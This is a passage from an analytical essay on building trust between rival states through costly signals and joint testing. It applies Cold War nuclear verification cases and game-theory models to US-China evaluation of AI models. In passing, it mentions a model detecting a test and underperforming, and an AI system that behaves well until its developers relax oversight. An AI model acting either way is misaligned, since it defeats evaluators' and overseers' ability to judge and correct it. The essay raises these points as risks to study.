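The left side is its expected payoff from being faithful, and the right side is what it gets if it cheats and its partner takes it for an exploiter. When t is below two-thirds, this simplifies to α ≤ 2t / (2 − 3t). By the same reasoning, an exploiter will cheat at once, instead of posing as trustworthy, if α ≥ 3t / (2 − t).

| Trust in motives (t) | Largest α a trustworthy state will risk | Smallest α at which an exploiter stops posing | Can the first round tell them apart? |
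|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.29 | 0.33 | No |
| 30% | 0.55 | 0.53 | Only just |
| 40% | 1.00 | 0.75 | Yes |
| 50% | 2.00 | 1.00 | Yes |

With these payoffs, no first round works if trust is below about 29%. Kydd, however, argues that states that only want security can reassure each other "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with". His conclusion differs because, under his payoffs, both kinds of state gain equally from being believed, so a suitable first round always exists.

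The right size for a first step can still be hard to find. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, tested Kydd's model with payoffs of this kind. When trust is one-third, the size of the first step (α) can be anywhere between 0.67 and 2. When trust is 10%, it has to be between 0.20 and 0.25. A very suspicious government would therefore have to judge its first step precisely, without knowing its rival's payoffs.

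### Do costly steps persuade people?

Yoder and Haynes recruited 321 people, almost all undergraduates, and paired them at random for many two-round games. They gave each player either trustworthy or exploitative payoffs and told them nothing about their partner except the chance that the partner was trustworthy, which was one-third, one-half or two-thirds. The second round paid up to a dollar, and the first paid between 0.2 and 2 times as much. Between rounds, players earned 50 cents if they correctly guessed their partner's type.

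The results were in the direction Kydd predicted. At the lowest first-round stakes, trustworthy players made fewer than 60% of the cooperative moves, so cooperation revealed little about whether a player was trustworthy. At the highest stakes, they made nearly 85%. Pairs of trustworthy players cooperated most often in the second round after a first round with intermediate stakes.

But low initial trust reduced cooperation far more than the theory predicts. When trust was one-third, 60% to 80% of trustworthy pairs failed to cooperate in the second round even after intermediate stakes. The theory predicts that all of them would cooperate when α was 0.8 or 1. Students playing for a dollar are a poor substitute for governments, which have advisers and intelligence services, but governments also have a harder task because nobody tells them their rival's possible payoffs or the odds that it is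 trustworthy.

A sacrifice meant to build trust may also deepen divisions in the country it is meant to reassure. *The Price of Peace* (2020) used two survey experiments to study American reactions to the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. People who needed reassurance least were the most likely to change their beliefs, so signals that involved a sacrifice drove opinions further apart. A Chinese concession on testing might likewise please Americans who already favour talks but fail to persuade the most suspicious members of Congress.

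Rewarding cooperation can make it less informative about a government's motives. *Trust, cooperation, and the tradeoffs of reciprocity* identifies a tension between getting a rival to cooperate now and building trust over time. If the United States rewarded every Chinese safety measure, even an exploitative government would have a reason to adopt some. Sheehan's approach avoids this problem, since safety work done without a reward is better evidence that a government cares about safety. Such a government might still exploit a rival, though.

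### Which testing measures could reassure a rival?

The easiest forms of joint testing would reveal little about a state's motives. Agreeing on a glossary or a shared protocol requires almost no sacrifice, so a state that meant to exploit the cooperation could do it as readily as a trustworthy one. Publishing a model's weights can be a larger sacrifice, but Chinese developers already do it to spread their models widely, so it is weak evidence of their government's intentions.

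A visible delay is more promising. Suppose a state loses 4 units of business by holding back a model that failed an agreed test. A trustworthy state that values the extra safety at 2 has a net cost of 2, while an exploiter that values it at 1 has a net cost of 3. These costs just meet the requirement in the earlier example. The rival would also have to know that the model was otherwise ready for release, because a company might describe an ordinary technical delay as a sacrifice.

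A state could instead let its rival's testers question an unreleased model at short notice. An exploiter hiding a dangerous skill would have especially much to lose from this. But a trustworthy state would give away secrets too, and the trade-off in inspection could push its loss above 2.

Sharing a useful safety method might work better. A state that planned to exploit its lead would give up part of it by sharing, while a trustworthy state would benefit because its rival's models would become less dangerous. The rival would learn little about the sharing state's intentions if it already knew the method or if the method was minor.

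Domestic rules are another possible signal. A law that requires testing before release burdens a state about equally whatever its rival does, so a trustworthy state can adopt one with less fear of exploitation. China already requires models to be registered and tested, according to Sheehan. But its early rules were meant to control what AI produced and spread online, so a suspicious American could see them as evidence of censorship rather than concern for safety.

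### The seismic stations of 1986

In July 1985 the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev suspended Soviet nuclear tests without waiting for the United States to do the same. Kydd discusses Gorbachev's policies as a case of reassurance, and the suspension fits his theory because stopping tests for 19 months would set back a state racing to develop new warheads more than one that mainly wants security.

During the suspension, the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, proposed that American and Soviet scientists monitor both countries' test sites together. *The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project* (Cochran, 1987) describes the project, which Cochran negotiated. The Soviet government approved the idea within a week. On 9 July 1986, the scientists set up what *The World* (Los Angeles Times, 1986) called the first Western monitoring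 station at a Soviet nuclear test site. By the end of August, they had three stations in Kazakhstan, about 200 km from the site.

The scientists wanted to show that verification need not prevent a complete test ban, and to collect data for a monitoring network. Their instruments were sensitive enough to record a 0.01-kiloton chemical explosion from 255 km away.

The stations also helped to check an old American accusation that the Soviet Union had broken the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which limited both countries' weapons tests to 150 kilotons. The rock beneath Nevada absorbs more of an explosion's energy than the rock beneath Kazakhstan, so a Soviet explosion looks larger than an equal American one unless analysts correct for the difference. The American government had corrected too little. The stations helped to measure the difference by recording American tests from Kazakhstan,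 and Cochran reported that the early data were consistent with Soviet compliance.

Even good methods make some compliant tests look like violations. About 10 of more than 200 Soviet explosions since 1974 appeared to exceed the limit, depending on the method, but so did roughly the same number of American ones.

Both governments restricted the project. When the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987, it insisted on switching the stations off around each test. A military official flew in to oversee the shutdown, and at first the stations were off about half the time. The shutdowns did limited harm because the stations were meant to detect secret tests. Each shutdown also gave the Americans advance notice of a test, which the Soviet Union had not provided before.

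The American government would not let Soviet seismologists visit the planned stations around the Nevada site unless they first watched a nuclear explosion and a demonstration of its preferred measuring method. The Soviet side refused, so the scientists chose the sites in California from slides, rock samples and maps. Cochran thought the government was obstructing the project because it opposed a complete ban on nuclear tests. He supported a ban himself, so his account of the government's motives is partisan, but the visa conditions did hinder the project.

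The Soviet-American monitoring project is good evidence that joint technical work can begin before governments trust each other, but weaker evidence that such work builds trust, because the American government remained unconvinced. Amramina and Pilipenko (2018), in *The Soviet-American project to monitor underground nuclear tests*, write that unreliable monitoring had been a reason for distrust and a pretext for delaying talks. Better measurements can remove that reason for distrust, but a government that wants a delay can look for another pretext.

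Private researchers from the United States and China could do something similar by testing published models together. The comparison with seismic monitoring is less useful for unreleased models, because AI testers need to query the model itself, whereas a seismometer 200 km away can detect an explosion without revealing how the bomb works.

### The Joint Verification Experiment

The two governments began their own joint measurements in 1988, while they still disagreed about how to verify the 1974 treaty, which the United States had not ratified. At a summit in Washington in December 1987, they agreed to carry out one nuclear explosion at each country's test site and have scientists from both countries measure the yield, or energy released. The first explosion took place in Nevada on 17 August 1988 and the second near Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, on 14 September.

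The American government wanted to use a method called CORRTEX. Technicians lower an electrical cable into a hole near the bomb. As the shock wave from the explosion spreads, it crushes and short-circuits the cable. Instruments record how fast the cable shortens, which gives the speed of the shock wave. Scientists estimate the bomb's yield from this speed and the properties of the rock.

The Soviet side favoured seismic measurements from a distance. According to Cochran, Soviet experts thought CORRTEX was useful for measuring a country's own tests but unreliable for checking a rival's. If the inspectors did not know the exact position of the equipment or the properties of the rock, their estimate could be wrong by a factor of two or more. A host could cheat by giving them false information about either. The experiment let both sides try their methods on the same explosions.

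The governments had a stake in the experiment's result. On the day of the Nevada test, the White House said in a statement that it hoped to persuade the Soviet Union to accept routine use of CORRTEX (Reagan Library, 1988). On the day of the Semipalatinsk test, with little time for analysis, it issued a second statement declaring that the experiments had demonstrated the method's effectiveness (Reagan Library, 1988).

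The negotiators then returned to Geneva to work on verification procedures, and the two countries ratified the treaty in 1990. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* says the scientists' work made ratification possible. It quotes Evgeny Avrorin, a Soviet participant, who recalled that the two sides built trust "step-by-step". An American colleague told him he had imagined Soviet people quite differently.

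Both sides of the dispute over whether trust must come first can cite this case. The James Martin Center describes the experiment as a product of the thaw in relations after Gorbachev came to power, so some political trust came first, as Chen would expect. Joint work then increased trust between the scientists and helped the governments settle a technical disagreement, as Xiao would expect. The thaw might have led to ratification without the experiment, so the experiment's separate effect is hard to judge.

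American and Chinese testers could use the same basic design to test a published AI model. But AI capabilities are harder to measure than a bomb's yield, which is a single physical quantity, and a model might detect a test and underperform. AI testers might also learn techniques that their own country lacked, whereas each side's nuclear scientists already knew how to build the weapons. The treaty was ratified 16 years after it was signed, while developers now replace leading AI models within months.

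### Nuclear-weapon locks

The United States shared the basic idea of nuclear-weapon locks with the Soviet Union much earlier, when relations were worse. In the early 1960s it began fitting some of its weapons with permissive action links, which prevent anyone from arming a weapon without a code. The United States would be safer if a rogue Soviet officer could not launch a weapon, even if the Soviet government offered nothing in return. This is the closest of the three cases to Sheehan's approach.

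*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes a 2024 study by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding of how the United States cooperated, or failed to cooperate, on nuclear safety with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. According to the paper, Ding found that complicated safety technologies are harder to share. Experts from both sides have to work closely together and may expose sensitive information, so they need a high degree of trust. One country can tell another about the idea of a coded lock much more easily than it can help to build an advanced one into a warhead.

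The same is true of AI tests, whose full tasks and tools reveal far more than a rough description does. A testing method can also help a developer improve a model, whereas a lock does not make a bomb more powerful.

The locks do not show that sharing builds trust. By Kydd's reasoning, the Soviet Union could not learn much about American motives from a gesture that required little sacrifice and made the United States safer. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 and the negotiations that followed probably had a far larger effect on US-Soviet relations in those years.

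### Is cooperation possible only where it matters least?

The strategist Colin Gray argued in *House of Cards* (1992) that arms control fails when states need it most, because the more strongly two states want to fight each other, the less willing they are to accept serious limits on their weapons. According to the book's description on LibraryCat, agreements are therefore "either impossible or unimportant". In *Why Arms Control Must Fail* (2025), Trachtenberg similarly argues that Americans wrongly assume their opponents share their goals and will accept agreements that make everyone safer.

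The 1974 treaty partly supports Gray. Both governments had said they would observe its 150-kiloton limit long before they ratified it, so ratification barely changed which weapons they could test. The Joint Verification Experiment did not produce the complete ban that Cochran wanted, which would have restricted them far more.

Gray's objection is also consistent with a difficulty in Kydd's theory. The steps that suspicious governments find easy to accept may carry too little risk to reveal their motives, while more convincing steps may be too risky to take. On AI, the two countries might readily agree to test together whether models invent facts, but still refuse to test the models' hacking skills together. The joint testing would then give them little new reason to trust each other.

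The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* argues that restraint and political relations reinforce each other, so governments need not wait for good relations before negotiating. Events from 1986 to 1990 fit this view, although Gorbachev's wider policies also changed relations during that time.

In *Post-Cold War Control of Conventional Arms*, Bauer defends a broader idea of arms control that includes exchanging information and building confidence as well as limiting weapons. This weakens Gray's claim, since a modest exchange can be useful even if neither side gives up a weapon. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that scholars often talk past each other because they do not explain how a given limit would prevent war. A joint AI test needs the same kind of explanation. It might prevent an accident without making either government less hostile.

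Gray's argument is strongest when states arm because they want to fight or dominate each other. In a trust dilemma, they arm out of fear, and an agreement can be both possible and important. The argument's strength also depends on what the states are testing for. Neither government wants to lose control of its own models, so they have a common interest in tests for that danger. But both may want models that can attack the other's computer networks, and Gray's pessimism is more convincing for tests of that ability.

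### The missing failures

In all three Cold War cases, the United States and the Soviet Union managed to share something. Historians and participants have more to write about when a project produces stations, data or a treaty than when officials reject a proposal. The James Martin Center's account of the 1988 experiment, for example, belongs to an archive about successful cooperation between American and Russian laboratories and relies heavily on people who took part.

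Joint work can look more effective than it is if researchers write about successes more often than failures. Suppose rivals tried to build trust through technical projects 20 times and succeeded 5 times. If researchers wrote about four of the successes but only three of the failures, a reader would see a success rate of 57%, when the true rate was 25%. Jeffrey Ding's study is useful partly because it includes failed cooperation. A better test would start with every proposal for joint work, including those that governments rejected, and track the outcome of each one.

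MacCarthy and Schonander think the US-China meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024 went badly partly because the Americans sent technical experts while the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials, so the discussion drifted towards politics and trade. A lack of trust is therefore not a full explanation of the failure, since the governments could have fixed this problem by sending different people.

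## Is every outcome reachable under mistrust also reachable under trust?

The United States and the Soviet Union measured each other's nuclear explosions while each still doubted the other. If mistrustful states can do that much, it seems obvious that trusting states could do at least as much. The full argument goes like this:

1. Trusting states can sign the same agreements, run the same tests and send the same inspectors as mistrustful states.
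2. Trust takes none of these options away.
3. Trusting states can also cooperate in ways that mistrustful states would refuse, for example by relying on a promise that nobody checks.
4. The outcomes that trusting states can achieve therefore include everything that mistrustful states can achieve, and more.

Nobody appears to have published the "inclusion argument" in this form. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), which is about competing companies, comes close. It argues that when one party trusts another more, it expects to gain more from cooperating, and that better incentives to cooperate can also increase trust. This is a reason to think that trust makes more outcomes reachable, but it doesn't show that trust never rules any out.

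### Where the argument holds

The argument is true of available outcomes, meaning those the states could bring about if both chose to. Their beliefs don't change which outcomes these are, so trusting and mistrustful states have the same available outcomes. Even the unchecked promise is available to mistrustful states, although they would be unwise to rely on it.

The claim also holds when trust only relaxes a condition that an agreement has to meet. In the earlier inspection example, a state that feared its rival was strongly tempted to cheat needed a 75% chance of catching it in time, while a less suspicious state needed only a one-in-three chance. An inspection system with an 80% chance is good enough for both. Any system that would deter the rival a suspicious state fears would also deter the milder rival a trusting state expects, and some weaker systems would deter only the milder one.

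In *The Use of Information in Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, Kandori (1992) proved a similar result for players who meet repeatedly and see only an imperfect signal of what the others have done. With a better signal, the players can sustain every payoff they could sustain with a worse one, and others besides. One signal counts as better than another if adding random noise to the first would reproduce the second.

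Players with a precise signal can always agree to act on a deliberately blurred version of it, as Sugaya and Wolitzky (2018) explain in *Maintaining Privacy in Cartels*. Suppose two states can keep an agreement when a public monitoring report exposes cheating 60% of the time. If a new method exposes it 80% of the time, they can draw lots in public to ignore a quarter of the alarms, which brings the rate back to 60%. Trusting states could likewise always behave as if they were suspicious.

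### Limits of the comparison with information

Kandori's result depends on everyone seeing the same signal. When players have private information, nobody can make them ignore it, and it may help them cheat. Suppose cheating would gain a state 4 in half of all months and nothing in the others, and the state would lose 3 when the agreement collapsed. A state that can't tell the months apart expects to gain only 2 by cheating, which is less than it would lose, so it complies, but a state that can tell them apart cheats in a month when it would gain 4.

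Sugaya and Wolitzky suggest that this is why some cartels hid information from their own members. In a cartel that sold isostatic graphite, the firms passed around a calculator and each secretly entered its sales, so they learned only the total. In cartels like this one, each firm was supposed to stay out of the others' home markets. With detailed figures, a firm could have seen when a rival's market was most worth entering. States that regularly saw each other's test scores might likewise learn when a secret advance would benefit them most.

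*Information can wreck cooperation* (Kamada and Kominers, 2010) gives a further exception, an example with private signals in which players can achieve less when they know more about what their opponents can observe. *Less is More* (Kandori and Obara, 2003) gives another, a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which the players can achieve more as a public signal becomes less sensitive to their actions. Kandori's earlier theorem is consistent with both examples because it covers only some kinds of equilibrium.

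Players can agree to disregard a signal, but a government can't decide to stop believing that its rival is honest. This difference between information and trust matters more for the inclusion argument. A trusting government can still pay for inspectors as a suspicious one would, but it needs a reason to.

### Bad outcomes that trust removes

In the trust dilemma over a shared safety test, each state got 4 if both tested faithfully and 2 if both cheated. A state that cheated a faithful partner got 3, and the partner got 0. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024), in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, analyse games of this kind in which each state may also be a bad type that always cheats. They measure mistrust as the probability that the other state is bad, so mistrust here concerns the other state's motives.

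If the states choose at the same time, the earlier trust threshold applies, so mutual honesty is an equilibrium only if neither state thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that the other is bad. Mutual cheating is an equilibrium at every level of trust, even if each state is certain that the other means well, because each may still expect the other to cheat out of fear. Trust in motives therefore makes mutual honesty possible without ruling out any outcome that was possible under mistrust, consistent with the inclusion argument.

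Both states have to trust each other. If B is sure of A's motives but A sees a 50% chance that B is bad, A will cheat. B can work this out and will cheat too.

Trust in conduct rules out mutual cheating if each state is more than two-thirds sure that the other will test faithfully, because neither then has any reason to cheat. This is close to a truism, since it means that states cooperate when they expect cooperation, but it makes the inclusion argument false as stated, because mistrustful states can reach mutual cheating.

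Trust in motives can have the same effect if the states take turns. Suppose A tests first and publishes its records, and B reads them before running its own test. B never mistakes a sham test for an honest one, but it mistakes an honest test for a sham 10% of the time. If A cheats, B sees this and cheats too, so A gets 2. If A is honest, a well-meaning B that reads the records correctly is also honest, and A gets 4. Let m be the probability that B means well. Honesty is then worth at least 4 × 0.9 × m to A, which is more than 2 when m is above about 56%.

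The table shows what well-meaning states do in equilibrium when each has the same level of trust in the other's motives.

| | Each is 50% sure of the other | Each is 80% sure of the other |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose at once | Both cheat | Both are honest, or both cheat |
| A goes first | Both cheat | A is honest, and so is B unless it misreads A's records |

When A goes first, more trust replaces mutual cheating with a better outcome. Taking turns helps because A knows B will respond to what it does. But if B misread honest tests more than 25% of the time, A would need more trust to go first than to choose at the same time as B.

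The inclusion argument can fail even in a weaker form, which claims that for any outcome mistrustful states can reach, trusting states can reach one at least as good. A defender could retreat to this form because no one would regret losing mutual cheating as a possible outcome.

### Checks that a trusting state would drop

Suppose A relies on safety tests that B runs on its own models, and can check a result by repeating the test at a cost of 1. If A doesn't check, a cheating B always lets a dangerous failure through, and an honest B does so 5% of the time because testing is difficult. A check always finds the failure. An undetected failure costs A 10 and everyone else 20.

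If p is the probability that B is honest, the chance of a failure without a check is

(1 − p) + 0.05p = 1 − 0.95p.

A therefore saves 10 − 9.5p on average by checking. This is more than the 1 it gives up to check only if p is below about 0.947.

| Probability that B is honest (p) | Chance of failure without a check | Average saving to A | Average saving to everyone, including A | Does A check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
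| 50% | 52.5% | 5.25 | 15.75 | Yes |
| 90% | 14.5% | 1.45 | 4.35 | Yes |
| 95% | 9.75% | 0.98 | 2.93 | No |
| 100% | 5% | 0.50 | 1.50 | No |

When A trusts B completely, the benefit of a check to A is only half of what the check costs, while the benefit to the world is one and a half times the cost. A can still check, but no longer has a reason to. Checking every test is an option at any level of trust, but that outcome is reachable only when trust is below 94.7%.

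In this example, A drops the checks because it bears only a third of the harm they prevent. This is not a mistake, and A's estimate of B's honesty may be exactly right.

More trust can leave both states worse off. Suppose A and B are both honest and can check each other's tests, and that 15 of the 20 units of harm to others fall on the state whose model failed. If each is only 50% sure that the other is honest, both check, at a loss of 1 each, and no failure gets through. If each is certain, neither checks, and each loses an average of 0.05 × 10 from the other's failures and 0.05 × 15 from its own, or 1.25 in all. Neither would run a second test of its own models, because that would reduce its loss by only 0.75.

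These two pairs of states have the same laws, models and inspectors. They differ only in what they believe about each other, and the mistrustful pair does better.

The example depends on how often honest testers fail. If they failed more than 10% of the time, A would check even a partner it trusted completely. If they failed less than about 3% of the time, checks on an honest partner would not be worthwhile for anyone, so A would be right to drop them. Between those rates, complete trust leads A to drop checks that would be worthwhile for the world as a whole. Nobody knows the true rate for AI safety tests. The allied network found that small changes in method can greatly affect results, so it would be rash to assume that honest testers almost never miss anything.

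### Precautions that states take to win trust

A state sometimes takes a precaution partly to convince its rival that it means well. *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* explains when this can work, but its theory also implies that a state has less reason to take such precautions if its rival already trusts it.

Suppose a trustworthy state would lose 1.5 by delaying a risky model release, while an exploitative state would lose 4. As in the earlier example, winning its rival's trust is worth 2 to a trustworthy state and 3 to an exploitative one. Only the trustworthy state would delay, so a delay convinces the rival that the state is trustworthy. But if the rival already trusts it, the state would lose 1.5 by delaying and gain nothing, so it releases the model at once. If the delay would have spared other countries 5 units of harm, they are worse off because the two rivals trust each other.

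Such precautions should be most common when trust is neither high nor very low. If a rival deeply distrusts a state, the state may be unable to convince it with any gesture, and so has no reason to try. Once a delay has convinced the rival, the state has less reason to delay the next release.

This matters only for precautions that a state would not take for its own benefit. If a government is delaying a model because it fears the model itself, it will keep doing so whatever its rival thinks.

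### When "trust" means fewer checks

In the checking example, trust is a belief that leads to fewer checks, but some researchers make fewer checks part of what trust means. Keating and Ruzicka (2014), in *Trusting relationships in international politics*, argue that the best sign of trust between states is that they stop hedging (protecting themselves in case the other side lets them down), or never start. The usual signs, such as how often states cooperate, would wrongly suggest that the United States and the Soviet Union trusted each other. Keating and Ruzicka see a better example of growing trust in the alliance between the United States and Japan.

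The inclusion argument fails on this definition. States that keep inspecting each other in case of cheating do not count as trusting, so they cannot have both trust and a full set of inspections. But this follows from how "trust" is defined, and does not settle whether states that think well of each other would check less.

Perret and colleagues, who also define trust as reduced monitoring, used a computer model to study how it affects cooperation. Players meet many times, and checking what a partner did reduces a player's payoff. The model includes players who always cooperate, always defect, or copy their partner's last move (tit-for-tat). Tit-for-tat players check every round. "Trust-based" cooperators do the same at first, but once they have seen enough cooperation they check only occasionally, in most runs with a 25% chance each round. If they catch a defection, they return to tit-for-tat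 permanently. Strategies with higher payoffs spread through the population.

The results mostly favour trust. In the prisoner's dilemma, adding trust-based strategies increased cooperation because they avoid most of the payoff loss from checking. In trust dilemmas, they made little difference unless players sometimes defected by accident. They helped then because a player who isn't checking misses an accidental defection that would make a tit-for-tat player retaliate. This differs from the checking example partly because the model has no outsiders, so an unnoticed defection harms only the partner.

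The best rate of checking also depended on the game. When Perret and colleagues lowered the chance of a check from 25% to 4%, cooperation increased in the trust dilemma but fell in the prisoner's dilemma. A government that doesn't know which game it is in therefore can't tell from this model how much to reduce checking.

There is a little evidence that people behave this way. Perret and colleagues cite an experiment in which one player entrusted money to another and could pay to learn what the other had done. People checked less when checking cost money, and they also checked less in later rounds. Nobody appears to have measured whether governments that trust each other check each other's AI tests less often.

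### Misplaced trust

Perret and colleagues also model a strategy that exploits trust by cooperating until its partner relaxes and then defecting. They compare it to an AI system that behaves well until its developers reduce their oversight, so a state could misplace its trust in a rival's AI system as well as in the rival.

Their formulas give the amount of checking needed to make such a betrayal unprofitable. Suppose a game lasts 50 rounds, the partner relaxes its checking after 3, and mutual cooperation is worth 1 per round. A defector earns 1.5 per round until its partner catches it, and nothing afterwards.

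| Chance of a check in each round | Average rounds of successful cheating | Earnings from betrayal | Earnings from continued cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4 | 6 | 47 |
| 4% | 21 | 32 | 47 |
| 1% | 38 | 56 | 47 |

Betrayal becomes worthwhile only when the chance of a check falls below about 2%. Even rare checks are a strong deterrent here because the two players will interact for a long time and gain little from a few rounds of cheating. If a single undetected violation could bring a lasting lead in AI, rare checks would not be enough.

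Overconfidence also leads to losses in the checking example. Suppose A is 97% sure that B is honest, but only 80% of the partners it judges this way are honest. A stops checking. Failures then get through 24% of the time, with an average loss of 2.4 to A and 4.8 to others, whereas a check would have reduced A's payoff by 1. Without checks, A also lacks its best way to discover that it was wrong.

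### Would wise states keep checking?

Someone could accept all these calculations and still argue that sensible states would keep checking each other, however much trust they had. One good reason to do so, Van Milders points out, is that even states that are confident of each other's present intentions can't rule out political changes that would make them foes. Another is that a state may trust its rival only because inspectors would catch any cheating, in which case it would still need the inspections.

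This reply works against misplaced trust and against any plan to abolish inspection completely, but not when A has good reason to be certain of B with or without checks. A then gains 0.5 from a check and gives up 1 to carry it out. Most of the benefit goes to others, so a government can reasonably stop checking and would have to be generous to continue.

In the example where the two states check each other, wisdom doesn't help either. Suppose again that each is certain the other is honest. A's check saves A 0.5 and B 0.75. The payoffs below are relative to no checks, with A's first in each cell.

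| | B checks | B doesn't check |
|---|---|---|
| A checks | 0.25, 0.25 | −0.5, 0.75 |
| A doesn't check | 0.75, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

Mutual checking is a prisoner's dilemma, because both states would gain from it but each does better by leaving the work to the other. Even states that trust each other's tests completely may therefore still need an agreement that makes them check. Such an agreement would be fairly easy to enforce if the two dealt with each other regularly, since each could see whether the other's inspectors had arrived and withdraw its own if they hadn't.

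Checking as much as possible is also unwise. *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026) describes a game in which AI agents working in teams could verify what their teammates did. The agent that never came to trust its teammates lost in every scenario where things went wrong, and 99% of its deaths came from penalties for indecision rather than from misplaced trust. All of these scenarios were won by the agent that came to trust its teammates fastest. The game punished delay, so the results partly reflect its rules. But delay also harms governments, since testers who repeat every test on every model may finish after developers have released the next one.

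We can repair the inclusion argument by assuming that trusting states can and will bind themselves to checks they would later prefer to drop. States sometimes do this by treaty, but the assumption is a substantial one about politics, and it does not follow from the idea of trust.

### Designing an agreement that outlasts mistrust

Governments that mistrust each other, such as those of the United States and China, have a reason to accept checks, but they may lose that reason if relations improve. If they want the checks to continue even then, they should write this into the original agreement.

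One way to keep checks in place as trust grows is to justify them as a guard against honest error as well as cheating. If a treaty presents repeat tests only as a safeguard against deception, officials will have a good case for cutting them once they stop expecting deception, and each new inspection will look like an accusation. Honest testers may also have missed something, which is a reason to repeat tests whether or not the states trust each other.

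Stiles, in *Trust and Hedging in International Relations*, finds that most European microstates hedge instead of trusting their partners, accepting only arrangements that let them opt out, give them a large part in joint decisions, and expire after a time. These terms make it easier for a wary government to sign, but if inspections expire with everything else, two friendly governments can end them by doing nothing. The states could instead let limits on developers expire unless both renew them, but continue inspections until both vote to stop.

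Countries outside the agreement could help pay for the checks. In the original checking example, a check on an honest partner saves A 0.5 and others 1. If the others paid 0.6 towards each check, A would have a net gain of 0.1 and they would have a net gain of 0.4. They could also ask to see the results, which would make it harder for the two states to quietly drop the checks.

States could also make a precaution compulsory while it still helps to win trust. A government that is already delaying risky releases to reassure its rival loses little by promising to continue. If it made the same promise a few years later, when the rival no longer needed reassurance, it would give up faster releases and get nothing in return.

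Finally, each state should tell the other how it has interpreted the other's tests. Acemoglu and Wolitzky study a repeated version of their game in which the states take turns to go first, care only about the current round, and sometimes mistake a cooperative act for a hostile one. If both states know when this has happened, two well-meaning states eventually learn to cooperate. If only the state that made the mistake sees the misleading signal, the two can become stuck in permanent conflict, because neither knows what the other is reacting to. Suppose that, to save money, Chinese testers give a model only one attempt at each task, and American officials conclude that the testers wanted a low score. If the Americans say so, the Chinese testers can explain or run the test again. If the Americans say nothing and respond with a careless test, the Chinese side will see that test but not the reason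 for it.
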